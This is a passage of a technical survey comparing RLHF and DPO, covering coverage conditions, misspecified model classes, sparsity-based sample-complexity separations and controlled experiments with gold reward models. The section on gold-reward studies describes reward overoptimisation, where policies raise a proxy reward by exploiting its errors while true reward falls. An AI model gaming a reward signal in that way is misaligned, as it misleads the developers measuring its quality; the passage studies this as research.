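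Their proof uses algorithmic stability, meaning that replacing one training prompt barely changes the learned policy's value on any prompt. The rate does not explicitly depend on the number of features, though its constant depends on how unevenly the prompts cover them. For gradient ascent with T steps, the bound gains a term of order T^(−1/4), so matching the 1/√n rate takes about n² steps. With stochastic gradients, the term is of order T^(−1/8), and matching the rate takes about n⁴ steps, or 10^12 for a thousand prompts. These step counts come from a worst-case proof, and training may converge much sooner.

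In a restricted class, the best policy also depends on how common each kind of prompt is, and a small sample can misrepresent this. This bound does not include the resulting error.

### Corrections to DPO

Since DPO's coverage problem comes from the missing control on the penalty, Song and colleagues add that control. They show that if DPO searches only policies whose divergence from the reference is at most 2M/β, local coverage is enough. Their practical method, HyPO, approximates the restriction by minimising

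DPO loss + λ KL(π‖π_ref)

HyPO estimates the divergence using responses that the current policy generates, which requires no new human judgments. On a summarisation task with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49. With Pythia-1.4B, the preference rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and the divergence fell from 45 to 27.

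In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed another correction, which changes the penalty itself. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio π/π_ref under π, whereas the KL divergence averages its logarithm. In the example above, where a response goes from a probability of 10^−20 to 1%, the average ratio is about 10^16. χPO changes DPO only slightly, by making the implicit reward β times the sum of the ratio and its logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove a 1/√n bound against any policy that the data cover well, much like the guarantee for pessimistic RLHF. The proof requires the policy class to contain the optimal policy for the new penalty.

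These corrections address poor coverage, not a policy class that cannot express the reward. In the symmetric example, every response is well covered, but HyPO, like DPO, still returns the uniform policy because that policy minimises both terms of HyPO's loss.

### Guarantees against the best policy in the class

Most of the bounds so far measure the loss against a policy that a restricted class may not contain.

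| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Size of the loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, pessimistic RLHF | Linear true reward | √(d/n) | Expected reward of any covered policy |
| Nika and colleagues, RLHF | Linear true reward, π* in Π | √(d_R/n), plus policy bias | Highest expected reward of any policy |
| Nika and colleagues, DPO | Linear true reward, π* in Π | d_P/(βn), plus policy bias | Highest expected reward of any policy |
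| Song and colleagues, DPO | Small reward error e, global coverage | C_global √e | V* |
| Song and colleagues, RLHF | Small reward error e, bounded reward model, local coverage | C_local √e | V* |
| Zhao and colleagues, two-round RLHF | Realisable reward, all policies available | d/(βn) | V* |
| Li, Yi and colleagues, RLHF | Known linear reward, π* in Π | 1/√(number of prompts) | V* |

For RLHF, a bound against V_Π requires only a realisable reward class. Let π_Π be the oracle policy and let π̂ be the policy in Π with the highest regularised value under r̂. Since π̂ does at least as well as π_Π under r̂, the penalties cancel and

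V_Π − V(π̂) ≤ E[r − r̂ under π_Π] + E[r̂ − r under π̂]

When the data cover both policies well, the right-hand side is of order √(d_R/n). This is the finite-data counterpart of the theorem that RLHF reaches V_Π when F contains r. DPO has no such bound, because its shortfall can stay positive even with unlimited data.

Empirical welfare maximisation, a method from econometrics that Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov analysed in 2018, needs neither class to be realisable. A planner must choose a rule for assigning a treatment, such as job training, from a limited class of simple rules. The data come from an experiment that assigned treatments at random with known probabilities. To estimate the average outcome under each rule, the planner counts only people who received the treatment the rule would have assigned them, and weights each person's outcome by the inverse of the probability of receiving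 that treatment. The planner then picks the rule with the highest estimate.

The estimate is unbiased for every rule, whether or not the class contains the best rule of all. If no estimate in the class is off by more than a, the chosen rule is at most 2a worse than the best rule in the class. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove a bound of order

(M/κ) √(v/n)

where M limits the size of the outcomes, κ is the smallest probability of any treatment, and v measures the complexity of the class. The rate is the best possible in the worst case.

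The method does not transfer directly to language models, for two reasons. First, κ would be the probability of the least likely response, which is far too small for the bound to be informative. Second, annotators report which response they prefer, not the reward of each. Weighted comparisons can give an unbiased estimate of a policy's win rate against the reference, so the method could find a policy in Π with nearly the highest win rate, but estimating V still requires a model that converts preferences into rewards.

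The goal of agnostic reinforcement learning is the same kind of guarantee for problems with several steps. The learner receives rewards and must find nearly the best policy in Π without assuming that any class contains the true values or dynamics. In 2023, Zeyu Jia and colleagues introduced the spanning capacity of a policy class, the largest number of different state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step in any deterministic environment. They proved that bounded spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for this kind of learning if the learner can restart from any state and action.

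Text generation allows such restarts, because one can continue from any partial response. But a class of language models can produce an enormous number of different texts, so its spanning capacity is also very large. A realisable reward model avoids the dependence on spanning capacity by using comparisons of some responses to predict the rewards of others.

### The missing calibration condition

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) removes a different assumption, that preferences follow the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that one response wins can be any increasing function of the difference in reward. Kallus proposes three methods for fitting a policy when this function is unknown. For one of them, if the policy class is simple, the policy error falls as √(log n/n). In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, DPO did well when the curve was logistic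 and got worse as the curve departed from that shape, while this method stayed accurate.

The theorems assume that the policy class contains π*, and Kallus discusses what they would need without this assumption. Each method would then approach the policy in the class that best fits the preferences by that method's own criterion. A bound would therefore include an estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and an approximation error, which is the distance from this best-fitting policy to π*. The approximation error can be much larger than the smallest distance from π* that the class allows, because the criterion selects a policy for its fit to the preferences rather than its distance from π*.

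The missing condition would connect the two. Let ρ be the distance between a policy's implicit reward and that of π*, ignoring shifts and changes of scale that do not affect the final policy. The fit must get worse roughly in proportion to this distance. One precise version, with a squared distance, would be

a ρ² ≤ loss of fit ≤ b ρ²

for positive constants a and b. The upper inequality guarantees that a policy close to π* fits well. The lower one guarantees that a policy that fits well is close to π*. Together they put the best-fitting policy within √(b/a) times the smallest distance in the class. If the lower inequality fails, the criterion may be nearly flat and select a policy far from π*.

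For ordinary DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, a condition of this kind holds on the compared pairs. If a pair's true and implicit reward differences, Δ and d, both lie between −m and m, the loss of fit is at least (σ′(m)/2)(Δ − d)² and at most (1/8)(Δ − d)². At m = 2, DPO's root-mean-square error on these pairs is therefore at most 1.54 times the smallest possible in the class.

Such a condition would still not show that DPO reaches V_Π. It limits the reward error to a multiple of the smallest possible error, which is positive when the policy class is misspecified. The policy with the smallest error also may not be the oracle policy.

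### Sampling error and misspecification in one example

The example with rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 1 shows how the two kinds of error compare. Suppose annotators make n comparisons, split equally among the three pairs. With unlimited data, DPO's shortfall is 0.045.

With finite data, the estimate of θ has a variance of about 1.88/n. V curves downwards at DPO's solution with a second derivative of −0.377, so this variation costs about 0.355/n on average. The estimate is also too low by about 0.55/n on average. Since the oracle policy has a lower θ, this bias recovers about 0.097/n. DPO's expected shortfall is therefore approximately

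0.045 + 0.26/n

(If annotators choose each pair at random instead, the second term is about 0.31/n.) At n = 100, sampling adds less than 0.003 to the average shortfall. The policy's value varies more than this from one dataset to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.24/√n, or 0.024 at n = 100. This is because V is not flat at DPO's solution, so sampling error can raise or lower the value, but the gains and losses almost cancel on average.

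In the same example, RLHF has an expected shortfall of about 1.9/n when its reward class contains the true reward. Its sampling error is larger than DPO's, partly because it estimates two reward differences while DPO estimates one parameter. But at n = 1,000, the shortfall is about 0.002 for RLHF and 0.046 for DPO.

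## When a reward model needs fewer comparisons than DPO

When both classes are realisable, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy with unlimited data, but one may need fewer comparisons to get close to it. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a simple reward has a complicated optimal policy. They prove that learning the reward model can take far fewer comparisons than learning the policy, even though the two have the same number of parameters.

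### No difference when a response is a single choice

The effect can't arise in the linear bandit, where the model produces a whole response in one step. RLHF and DPO return the same policy there for any dataset when the linear reward model and the log-linear policy use the same features.

This still holds if most of the true weights are zero. A developer can exploit that fact by penalising nonzero weights in either method, with the same result.

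### The two-token task

Now let the response consist of two tokens, a and b, and let ψ(a) and ψ(a, b) be vectors of d known features. The reward model has weights θ₀ and θ₁ and scores the response as

βθ₀·ψ(a) + βθ₁·ψ(a, b)

The policy chooses a with probability proportional to π_ref(a) exp(θ₀·ψ(a)), and then b with probability proportional to π_ref(b|a) exp(θ₁·ψ(a, b)). Each has 2d weights. The true reward is

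r(a, b) = βs·ψ(a) + βψ₁(a, b)

where s has only k nonzero weights out of d, and ψ₁ is the first feature of the pair. This feature has a special form:

ψ₁(a, b) = ψ₁(b) + q·ψ(a)

where q is a dense vector, meaning that most of its weights are nonzero. The other features of the pair are simply those of b. The reference policy draws the second token from the same distribution whatever the first token was.

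The term q·ψ(a) is the same for every b, so it makes no difference to the choice of the second token. It does affect the reward of the whole response, so the policy has to account for it when choosing the first token. The optimal first token depends on the soft value introduced earlier, which here is

U(a) = βs·ψ(a) + β log E[exp(ψ₁(a, b))] = β(s + q)·ψ(a) + constant

The best first-token weights are therefore s for the reward model and s + q for the policy. With four features, s might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and q might be (0.2, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1). The reward model then needs one nonzero weight, and the policy needs four because s + q = (1.2, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1).

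Shi and colleagues simplify the learning problem in two ways. They give both methods the correct second-token weights, and their annotators compare only responses that repeat a token, such as aa and a′a′. The log-odds that aa wins are then β times the difference between a and a′ in one of these scores:

- true preferences: (s + q + e₁)·ψ
- reward model: (θ + q + e₁)·ψ
- DPO: (θ + e₁)·ψ

Here e₁ is the vector that picks out the first feature. Both methods still have d weights to learn, but the reward model's score already includes q.

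### Why sparse weights need less data

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies how accurately d unrestricted weights can be learned, where each weight is the hidden quality of one item. It proves that maximum likelihood has an average squared error of order d/n on the compared pairs, and that no method has a better worst-case rate.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study how far this falls when only k of the d weights are nonzero and their positions are unknown. The best possible rate is k log(d/k)/n. One way to reach it is to fit a separate model for every set of k features, but with 10 nonzero weights out of 10,000 there are about 3 × 10^33 sets.

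A practical alternative is to add γ‖θ‖₁ to the loss, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the problem stays convex. The guarantee follows from comparing the estimate ŵ with the true weights w. Since ŵ minimises the penalised loss L,

L(ŵ) + γ‖ŵ‖₁ ≤ L(w) + γ‖w‖₁

With n comparisons, chance variation tilts the loss at w by about 1/√n in each direction, and by about √(log d/n) in the worst of the d directions. If γ is at least that large, the penalty cancels whatever ŵ could gain by fitting the noise. The curvature of the loss then limits the squared error to a constant times γ‖w‖₁. A vector of bounded length with k nonzero entries has ‖w‖₁ of order √k at most, so the squared error is at most of order

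√(k log d/n)

The rate now depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. Yao and colleagues also prove a faster rate of k log d/n, but it requires a restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that no small group of features is nearly redundant in the data.

### The separation

Shi and colleagues apply the slower rate to the reward model and the lower bound from Shah and colleagues to DPO. The squared error in the reward differences, averaged over the compared pairs, is

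- at most of order √(k log d/n) for the ℓ1-penalised reward model
- at least of order d/n for DPO

The corresponding losses in regularised value are

- at most of order (k log d/n)^(1/4) for RLHF
- at least of order d/n for DPO

apart from factors that depend on how well the data cover the features. Both classes are realisable, so these losses are also shortfalls from the oracle value. Unlike the bound from Nika and colleagues, this one for DPO is a lower bound, so where it exceeds RLHF's upper bound, DPO does worse in at least some version of the task.

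For ordinary DPO, the standard large-sample formula for maximum likelihood gives an average squared error of at least 4d/n whatever the true weights are, so the d/n rate is not limited to bad cases.

### The range of n in which the bounds separate

RLHF's upper bound on the reward error falls as 1/√n and DPO's lower bound falls as 1/n, so they eventually cross. RLHF's is lower only while

n < d²/(k log d)

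For the policy losses, the condition is stricter:

n < d^(4/3)/(k log d)^(1/3)

If d = 10,000, k = 10, and all constants are set to 1, the bounds on the reward error cross at about 1.1 million comparisons, and the bounds on the policy loss cross at about 48,000.

| Bound | n = 20,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, reward error and policy loss (at least) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
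| RLHF, reward error (at most) | 0.068 | 0.030 | 0.0068 |
| RLHF, reward error at the faster rate (at most) | 0.0046 | 0.0009 | 0.00005 |
| RLHF, policy loss (at most) | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.082 |

At 20,000 comparisons, RLHF's bound on the reward error is about a seventh of DPO's, but its bound on the policy loss is still about half of DPO's. At 100,000, the policy bounds no longer distinguish the methods. RLHF may still have the better policy, because its actual loss may be far below its upper bound.

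The fourth root appears because the proof bounds RLHF's loss by the size of the reward error, while the bound for DPO uses the squared error. Zhao and colleagues showed that RLHF's loss also depends on the squared error when there is a KL penalty and the policy class is realisable. If coverage is good, their inequality would lower the bound on RLHF's policy loss to order √(k log d/n), and the policy bounds would then cross at the same point as the reward bounds. Under the restricted eigenvalue condition they would not cross, because RLHF's bound would be about 109 times lower than DPO's at every n.

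The scale of the features causes more trouble. The lower bound for DPO holds only if n is at least a constant times tr(Σ⁻¹), the sum of the reciprocals of Σ's eigenvalues. Here Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the compared pairs, and z is the difference in features. Shi and colleagues assume that this sum is of order d, so the bound applies from roughly 10,000 comparisons in the example. But if no feature vector is longer than L, the sum is at least d²/(4L²). It can be of order d only if L grows like √d, and the stated rates are for constant L. In the problem that Shah and colleagues study, where each item has its own weight, the sum is of order d² even for the best choice of pairs.

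If L is constant, the lower bound starts to apply only at about d² comparisons, or 10^8 in the example, which is well past the crossing at 1.1 million. The upper bound also improves, because it contains the typical size of a single feature, which shrinks like 1/√d if all features are equally strong. The crossing then moves to about d³/(k log d), or 10^10. If L grows like √d, the original range of 10,000 to 1.1 million still holds, but the constants in the upper bound can grow exponentially with √d, since they depend on the largest possible difference in reward. The simple rates therefore help explain why sparsity helps, but they give a poor estimate of how many comparisons it saves.

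### Whether the comparison is even-handed

The reward model in this comparison has a sparsity penalty and DPO does not. Without the penalty, the reward model would need as many comparisons as DPO. The reward model fits θ + q + e₁ and DPO fits θ + e₁, but θ is free in both. If the length of the sum has the same limit in both, maximum likelihood gives the same sum for any dataset, and RLHF returns the same policy as DPO.

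Giving DPO the same penalty would not help much, because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, while the best policy's weights are s + q. Penalising ‖θ − q‖₁ instead would work, because writing θ as q plus a remainder turns DPO's problem into the one that the penalised reward model solves, with the remainder in place of the reward weights. DPO would then have the same error bound as RLHF and return the same policy. This is an inference from the construction, and Shi and colleagues do not state it.

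| Method | Penalty on | Order of the squared reward error |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | nothing | d/n |
| DPO | nothing | d/n, with the same policy as RLHF |
| RLHF | ‖θ‖₁ | at most √(k log d/n) |
| DPO | ‖θ‖₁ | at least d/n in the worst case |
| DPO | ‖θ − q‖₁ | at most √(k log d/n), with the same policy as penalised RLHF |

DPO can use this penalty only if q is known before training, and in this task it is. The features and the reference policy determine q, because the logarithm of the average of exp(ψ₁(a, b)) over the reference policy's second tokens equals q·ψ(a) plus a constant. Computing this requires a sum over the vocabulary but no human judgments. The reward model also relies on knowing q, since its input includes q·ψ(a). In their proof for the reward model, Shi and colleagues define the kind of penalty DPO would need, one on the distance from a known vector.

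They nevertheless state in their theorem that the lower bound holds for any estimator of the DPO model. The proof takes the worst case over all dense vectors, which treats q as unknown. It therefore covers every version of DPO that ignores q, including the standard one, whose loss does not contain q, but not a version that computes q first. Yao and colleagues leave extending their sparse methods to DPO for future work.

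The remedy is easy here because the second-token weights are known and only one token remains to be summed over. If those weights were unknown, the dense part of the policy would change with every guess about them. For a long response, computing it would involve summing over a huge number of continuations. A DPO method that did this for each candidate reward would be solving the policy-optimisation problem inside its loss.

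Swamy and colleagues make a similar point. They say it is unclear how to restrict a direct search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, except by learning a simple reward and then optimising it. In their example of a maze, the reward can be learned by seeing that people prefer paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, but learning the policy directly from comparisons requires data that rank the possible directions at every cell. Someone with a map could work out the directions from the reward without further data, which is what the second stage of RLHF does. On this view, RLHF needs less data because it does more computation.

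DPO might also benefit from another kind of simplicity. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, study why DPO changes few of a network's parameters even without a sparsity penalty. For each comparison, they take the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. They find that over 90% of its entries are close to zero in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They attribute this to tokens the two responses share, whose contributions cancel.

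This could mean that DPO has fewer effective weights to learn than the network's size implies. But Sasaki and Sato do not bound the number of comparisons DPO needs. Their theory assumes that some update ranks every pair in the data correctly, which is impossible with noisy preferences once comparisons greatly outnumber weights. Sparse changes to a network's parameters also don't imply sparse weights on its features, and in the two-token task the optimal policy's weights are dense by construction.

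### How sparse real rewards are

The separation matters in practice only if people's preferences depend on just a few of the features that a reward model uses. Yao and colleagues argue that this is often so, for example when a buyer chooses a phone by its price and camera and ignores most other attributes. The features in a language model's last layer are harder to interpret than a phone's attributes. Sparsity also depends on how one describes the features, because rotating them usually turns a sparse weight vector into a dense one without changing the reward.

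Yao and colleagues tested the ℓ1 penalty on reward models for two preference datasets, rm-static and SHP. When they trained the whole network and penalised only the last layer, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by about one percentage point.

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, ℓ1 penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
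| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

These figures probably overstate the penalty's benefit a little, because they are for the penalty strength with the highest average accuracy. A cleaner test fixed the penalty at 0.5/√n in advance and trained only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features. With 800 to 3,200 comparisons, the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3 points.

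On rm-static, about 4.5% of the learned weights were nonzero with 800 comparisons and about 7.5% with 3,200. The results on SHP were nearly the same. An ℓ1 penalty produces zeros whether or not the true weights contain any, and the number of nonzero weights was still rising as comparisons were added, so the experiment does not show the true k. With so few comparisons per weight, a penalty that shrinks all the weights without setting any to zero might have helped too.

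If we nevertheless set k to roughly 150, the number of nonzero weights found with 3,200 comparisons, the slower bound for the reward model is below d/n only up to about 3,700 comparisons, again ignoring constants. The full rm-static dataset has 76,300. The faster bound is lower than d/n by a factor of only 1.8.

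## Controlled experiments on model class, data and reward models

Nobody can list all the policies a neural network can represent, so experimenters vary something related to the policy class, such as the number of trainable layers or the size of the model, and compare the trained policies. If another model supplies the true reward, they can also score those policies without asking people.

### Freezing part of GPT-2 Large

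Shi and colleagues tested their theorems for unlimited data on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of answers, and treated an existing harmlessness reward model, also based on GPT-2 Large, as the true reward. They then ran RLHF and online DPO on 10,000 prompts for three rounds, with three random seeds for each setting.

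The experiments froze the first half of the network's blocks (its repeated layers) to weaken the policy class, and trained only the reward model's last block and output head to weaken the reward model.

| Reward used by RLHF | Trainable part of the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Whole network | RLHF gains a clear advantage as the scale of the rewards rises |
| True reward | Second half of the blocks | RLHF does better |
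| Weak reward model | Whole network | Online DPO does better |
| Weak reward model | Second half of the blocks | Online DPO does better |

These tests implement RLHF by sampling pairs of responses from the policy and minimising E[(Δ − d)²] instead of using PPO, where Δ is the reward difference and d the implicit reward difference. On fresh samples, the gradient of this loss is −4β times the gradient of the regularised value, so minimising the loss is a faithful substitute for maximising that value directly. Online DPO trains on the same kind of pairs, using the exact win probability σ(Δ) computed from the true reward instead of a random label. When RLHF also uses the true reward, the two methods differ only in the error they correct, which is Δ − d for RLHF and σ(Δ) − σ(d) for DPO.

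This explains the effect of scale. Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, so an original reward difference of 1 became 0.4, 1 and 4. At the start of training, when d is zero, DPO responds to these scaled differences as though they were 99%, 92% and 48% of their size, respectively.

The same result casts doubt on whether the fully trainable network meets the theorem's condition. A class that contains π* can set d equal to Δ on every pair, which minimises both losses, so the two methods would agree at any scale after enough training. The gap at the largest scale means that the network cannot represent π* or training did not reach it. Either explanation could also account for some of RLHF's lead with half the blocks frozen.

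In the tests with a weak reward model, RLHF's reward model learned from a fixed dataset of safety preferences, whereas online DPO could use the true reward to label every new pair. RLHF therefore had poorer data as well as a weaker reward model, and the results don't separate the effects of the two.

Freezing layers shrinks a model class, but it only approximates the conditions in the theorems, which depend on whether the class contains r or π*. Shi and colleagues did not compute V_Π for either version of the network, so we don't know how far each method fell short of it. Their tests show only which method did better, and those results match the direction the theorems predict.

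To study limited data, Shi and colleagues also trained a reward model and a DPO model from the same fine-tuned network on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. They used PKU-SafeRLHF's labels for which answer is better and which is safer. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

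Shi and colleagues present the difference on GPT-2 as support for their sparse two-token construction. But the reward model's advantage in that construction depends on a sparsity penalty, and they don't mention one when describing the GPT-2 experiment, so the difference probably has another cause.

### A large reward model in place of annotators

Another design replaces human annotators with a large "gold" reward model. This model labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, then scores the resulting policies. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) introduced the design. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rises with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference, then falls as the policy exploits the proxy's errors. Rafael Rafailov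 and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods.

Gao and his co-authors also varied the size of the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies RLHF repeated over several rounds, reports that this did not affect the shape of the curve. Gao and his co-authors varied the amount of preference data too, but found no clean law for its effect.

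Aouad and colleagues propose such a law. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on up to 300,000 comparisons of responses from a fixed model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used the proxy to choose the best of N. In a second version, they reweighted the responses by the exponential of the proxy's reward, which approximates the unrestricted optimum for that reward.

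Neither version trains a policy, so the policy class cannot cause a loss. The experiment isolates the part of RLHF's shortfall that comes from the reward model.

They measured the gain in gold reward at the best N for each proxy. The gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than the √(log M) curve when the labels were noisy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%.

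The theory behind the law treats every response as having its own independent, normally distributed reward. Comparisons then reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset, and the gain of any policy with divergence K is at most

s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. More data helps only because it lets the policy choose from a larger set of known responses, and the best of a larger normal sample is only slightly better.

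This differs from the finite-data bounds for realisable classes, in which the value approaches a ceiling as n grows. Aouad and colleagues compared only curves that rise without limit, so they did not test directly for a ceiling, though the steady rise suggests that any ceiling lies beyond 300,000 comparisons. The law is also harder to apply because finding the best N requires the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have, and because the larger datasets covered more prompts. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, and some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts.

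### When the reward model cannot fit the truth

A proxy much smaller than the gold model may be unable to match it, however many comparisons it is trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data. The reward-modelling stage finds the member of F that best fits responses from the reference policy. As training changes the policy, a different member becomes the best fit to its responses, but RLHF keeps using the old one.

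Their remedy is to refit the reward model during training, weighting each comparison by

π(y₁)π(y₂) / (π_ref(y₁)π_ref(y₂))

which makes the old comparisons count as though the current policy had produced them. It needs no new labels. The example with true rewards 1, 2 and 0 shows how much this can achieve. Let β be 1, and restrict both the rewards in F and the implicit rewards of Π to the form (θ, −θ, 0). With equal numbers of each comparison, RLHF and DPO both reach a policy worth 1.109. Repeated reweighting with unlimited data moves RLHF to the policy that online DPO finds, worth 1.152, which is within 0.002 of the oracle value.

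With finite data, very large weights are a problem. If the policy has made each of two long responses 20,000 times as likely as before, their comparison gets a weight of 400 million and dominates the others. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this problem but introduces some bias. They also refit the reward model only at intervals, because refitting it after every update would take too much computation. They report that their method significantly outperformed both standard PPO and DPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

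### Judges of different sizes

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the sizes of the reward model and the policy. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 21,000 pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its labels, then used them to compare pairs of new stories while training policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO.

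With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, using larger judges as reward models kept improving it when the judges answered without reasoning, even when they were larger than the policy. Judge size helped less consistently when the judges reasoned before answering.

The reasoning judges matched the gold labels more accurately than judges that answered directly at every size, but they were usually worse for training. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy reached a higher peak rating with the direct judge. Raychev and colleagues used Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead normally means winning ten times out of eleven. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy peaked at 961 under the direct judge and 803 under the reasoning judge. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, so the gold evaluator would prefer its peak version to this one about 85%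 of the time. An untrained reasoning judge had produced a better policy by then, rated 542.

These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold evaluator matched only 79% of the Reddit rankings for stories written by people, and its accuracy on stories by the trained policies is unknown. A limited follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive. The ratings don't include a penalty for distance from the reference policy, so they can't be converted into a shortfall from V_Π.

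### The same comparisons and the same optimiser

Gold-reward studies show that the reward model matters, but they do not explain why training one separately would beat DPO on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues, who proved that the two methods perform equally well when their model classes match, looked for the reason in summarisation experiments with Pythia language models, using GPT-4o as the judge and three seeds per result.

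Comparisons of RLHF and DPO usually change the optimiser along with the data. Swamy and colleagues avoided this by using DPO's loss for both methods. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair for DPO. This is a form of RLHF, although they call it online DPO, because a reward model fitted to the original comparisons provides the new labels.

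This method beat ordinary DPO when both started from the same model and took the same number of gradient steps. It also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same human data, and the gain was larger than from a second pass of DPO. The advantage remained when they replaced GPT-4o's verdicts with a score that combines fit to the data with the divergence penalty. They then examined the possible explanations one by one.

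Swamy and colleagues argue that sampling fresh responses from the policy adds no information about people's preferences, so training on them is not better in itself. They add that, given the reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling.

That is not conclusive for a restricted policy class, where the policy DPO learns depends on which pairs it is trained on. Fresh pairs can still help there by focusing the policy's limited capacity on the responses it generates.

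Song and colleagues showed that DPO, unlike RLHF, does not directly limit how far the policy moves on responses outside the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap between the two methods, but note that adding the missing penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap in earlier work, and that some methods without an explicit penalty do well. Both arms of their own experiment used the same form of regularisation.

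Extra examples can make optimisation easier even if they are redundant, just as a Sudoku is easier with more squares filled in than are needed to determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the fine-tuning dataset. This nearly tripled the number of pairs that the reward model labelled but barely changed the win rate.

Reward models might make better use of varied data than policies do, which could explain why RLHF improves on DPO. The human comparisons involved summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation on a narrower dataset, with summaries only from the fine-tuned starting model and labels from GPT-4o. A round of RLHF still improved the policy that DPO had trained on this dataset.

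But RLHF from the starting model now only roughly matched DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this, because the reward model was relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. The result still suggests that some of RLHF's original advantage came from replacing other policies' summaries with the model's own.

A separate reward model might generalise better, scoring unfamiliar responses more accurately. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways to score a summary with the same network: a separate output head, the log-probability of the summary, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference's log-probability. The separate head predicted held-out comparisons best and the implicit reward worst. The same order appeared when each method chose the best of many new summaries. Because the difference was already present on familiar data, in the held-out comparisons,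 better generalisation to unfamiliar data could not be the root cause.

### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation from their third theorem, that RLHF searches a smaller set of policies because it first learns a simple reward. This explanation applies to summaries only if recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one and training tends to find simple functions first.

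As evidence that judging summaries is simple, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries nearly as well as one of equal size, and that a much larger one did no better. But in the creative-writing experiments, judges larger than the policy still helped. Raychev and colleagues warn against concluding that judging stories is harder than writing them, but the comparison at least suggests that the simplicity of the reward varies by task.

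If the explanation is right, RLHF's advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than generating. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks:

- They asked for summaries of only two words, so that choosing the words required little planning. A round of RLHF improved DPO's policy by about one percentage point at most.
- They replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. Scoring a summary then requires knowledge of the reference summary, and anyone who knows that can simply copy it. RLHF brought no improvement over DPO, while another pass of DPO helped slightly.

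They also trained both methods on smaller and smaller subsets of the human data, and RLHF's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues expect the lead to vanish with unlimited data and suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for that to happen. A misspecified policy class would also explain a steady lead.

### Verifying without generating

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They ask why a separate, or explicit, reward model ranks responses more accurately than an implicit one built on the same network. They prove that an implicit reward model need not learn to generate good responses in order to recognise them, contrary to a natural explanation of the difference.

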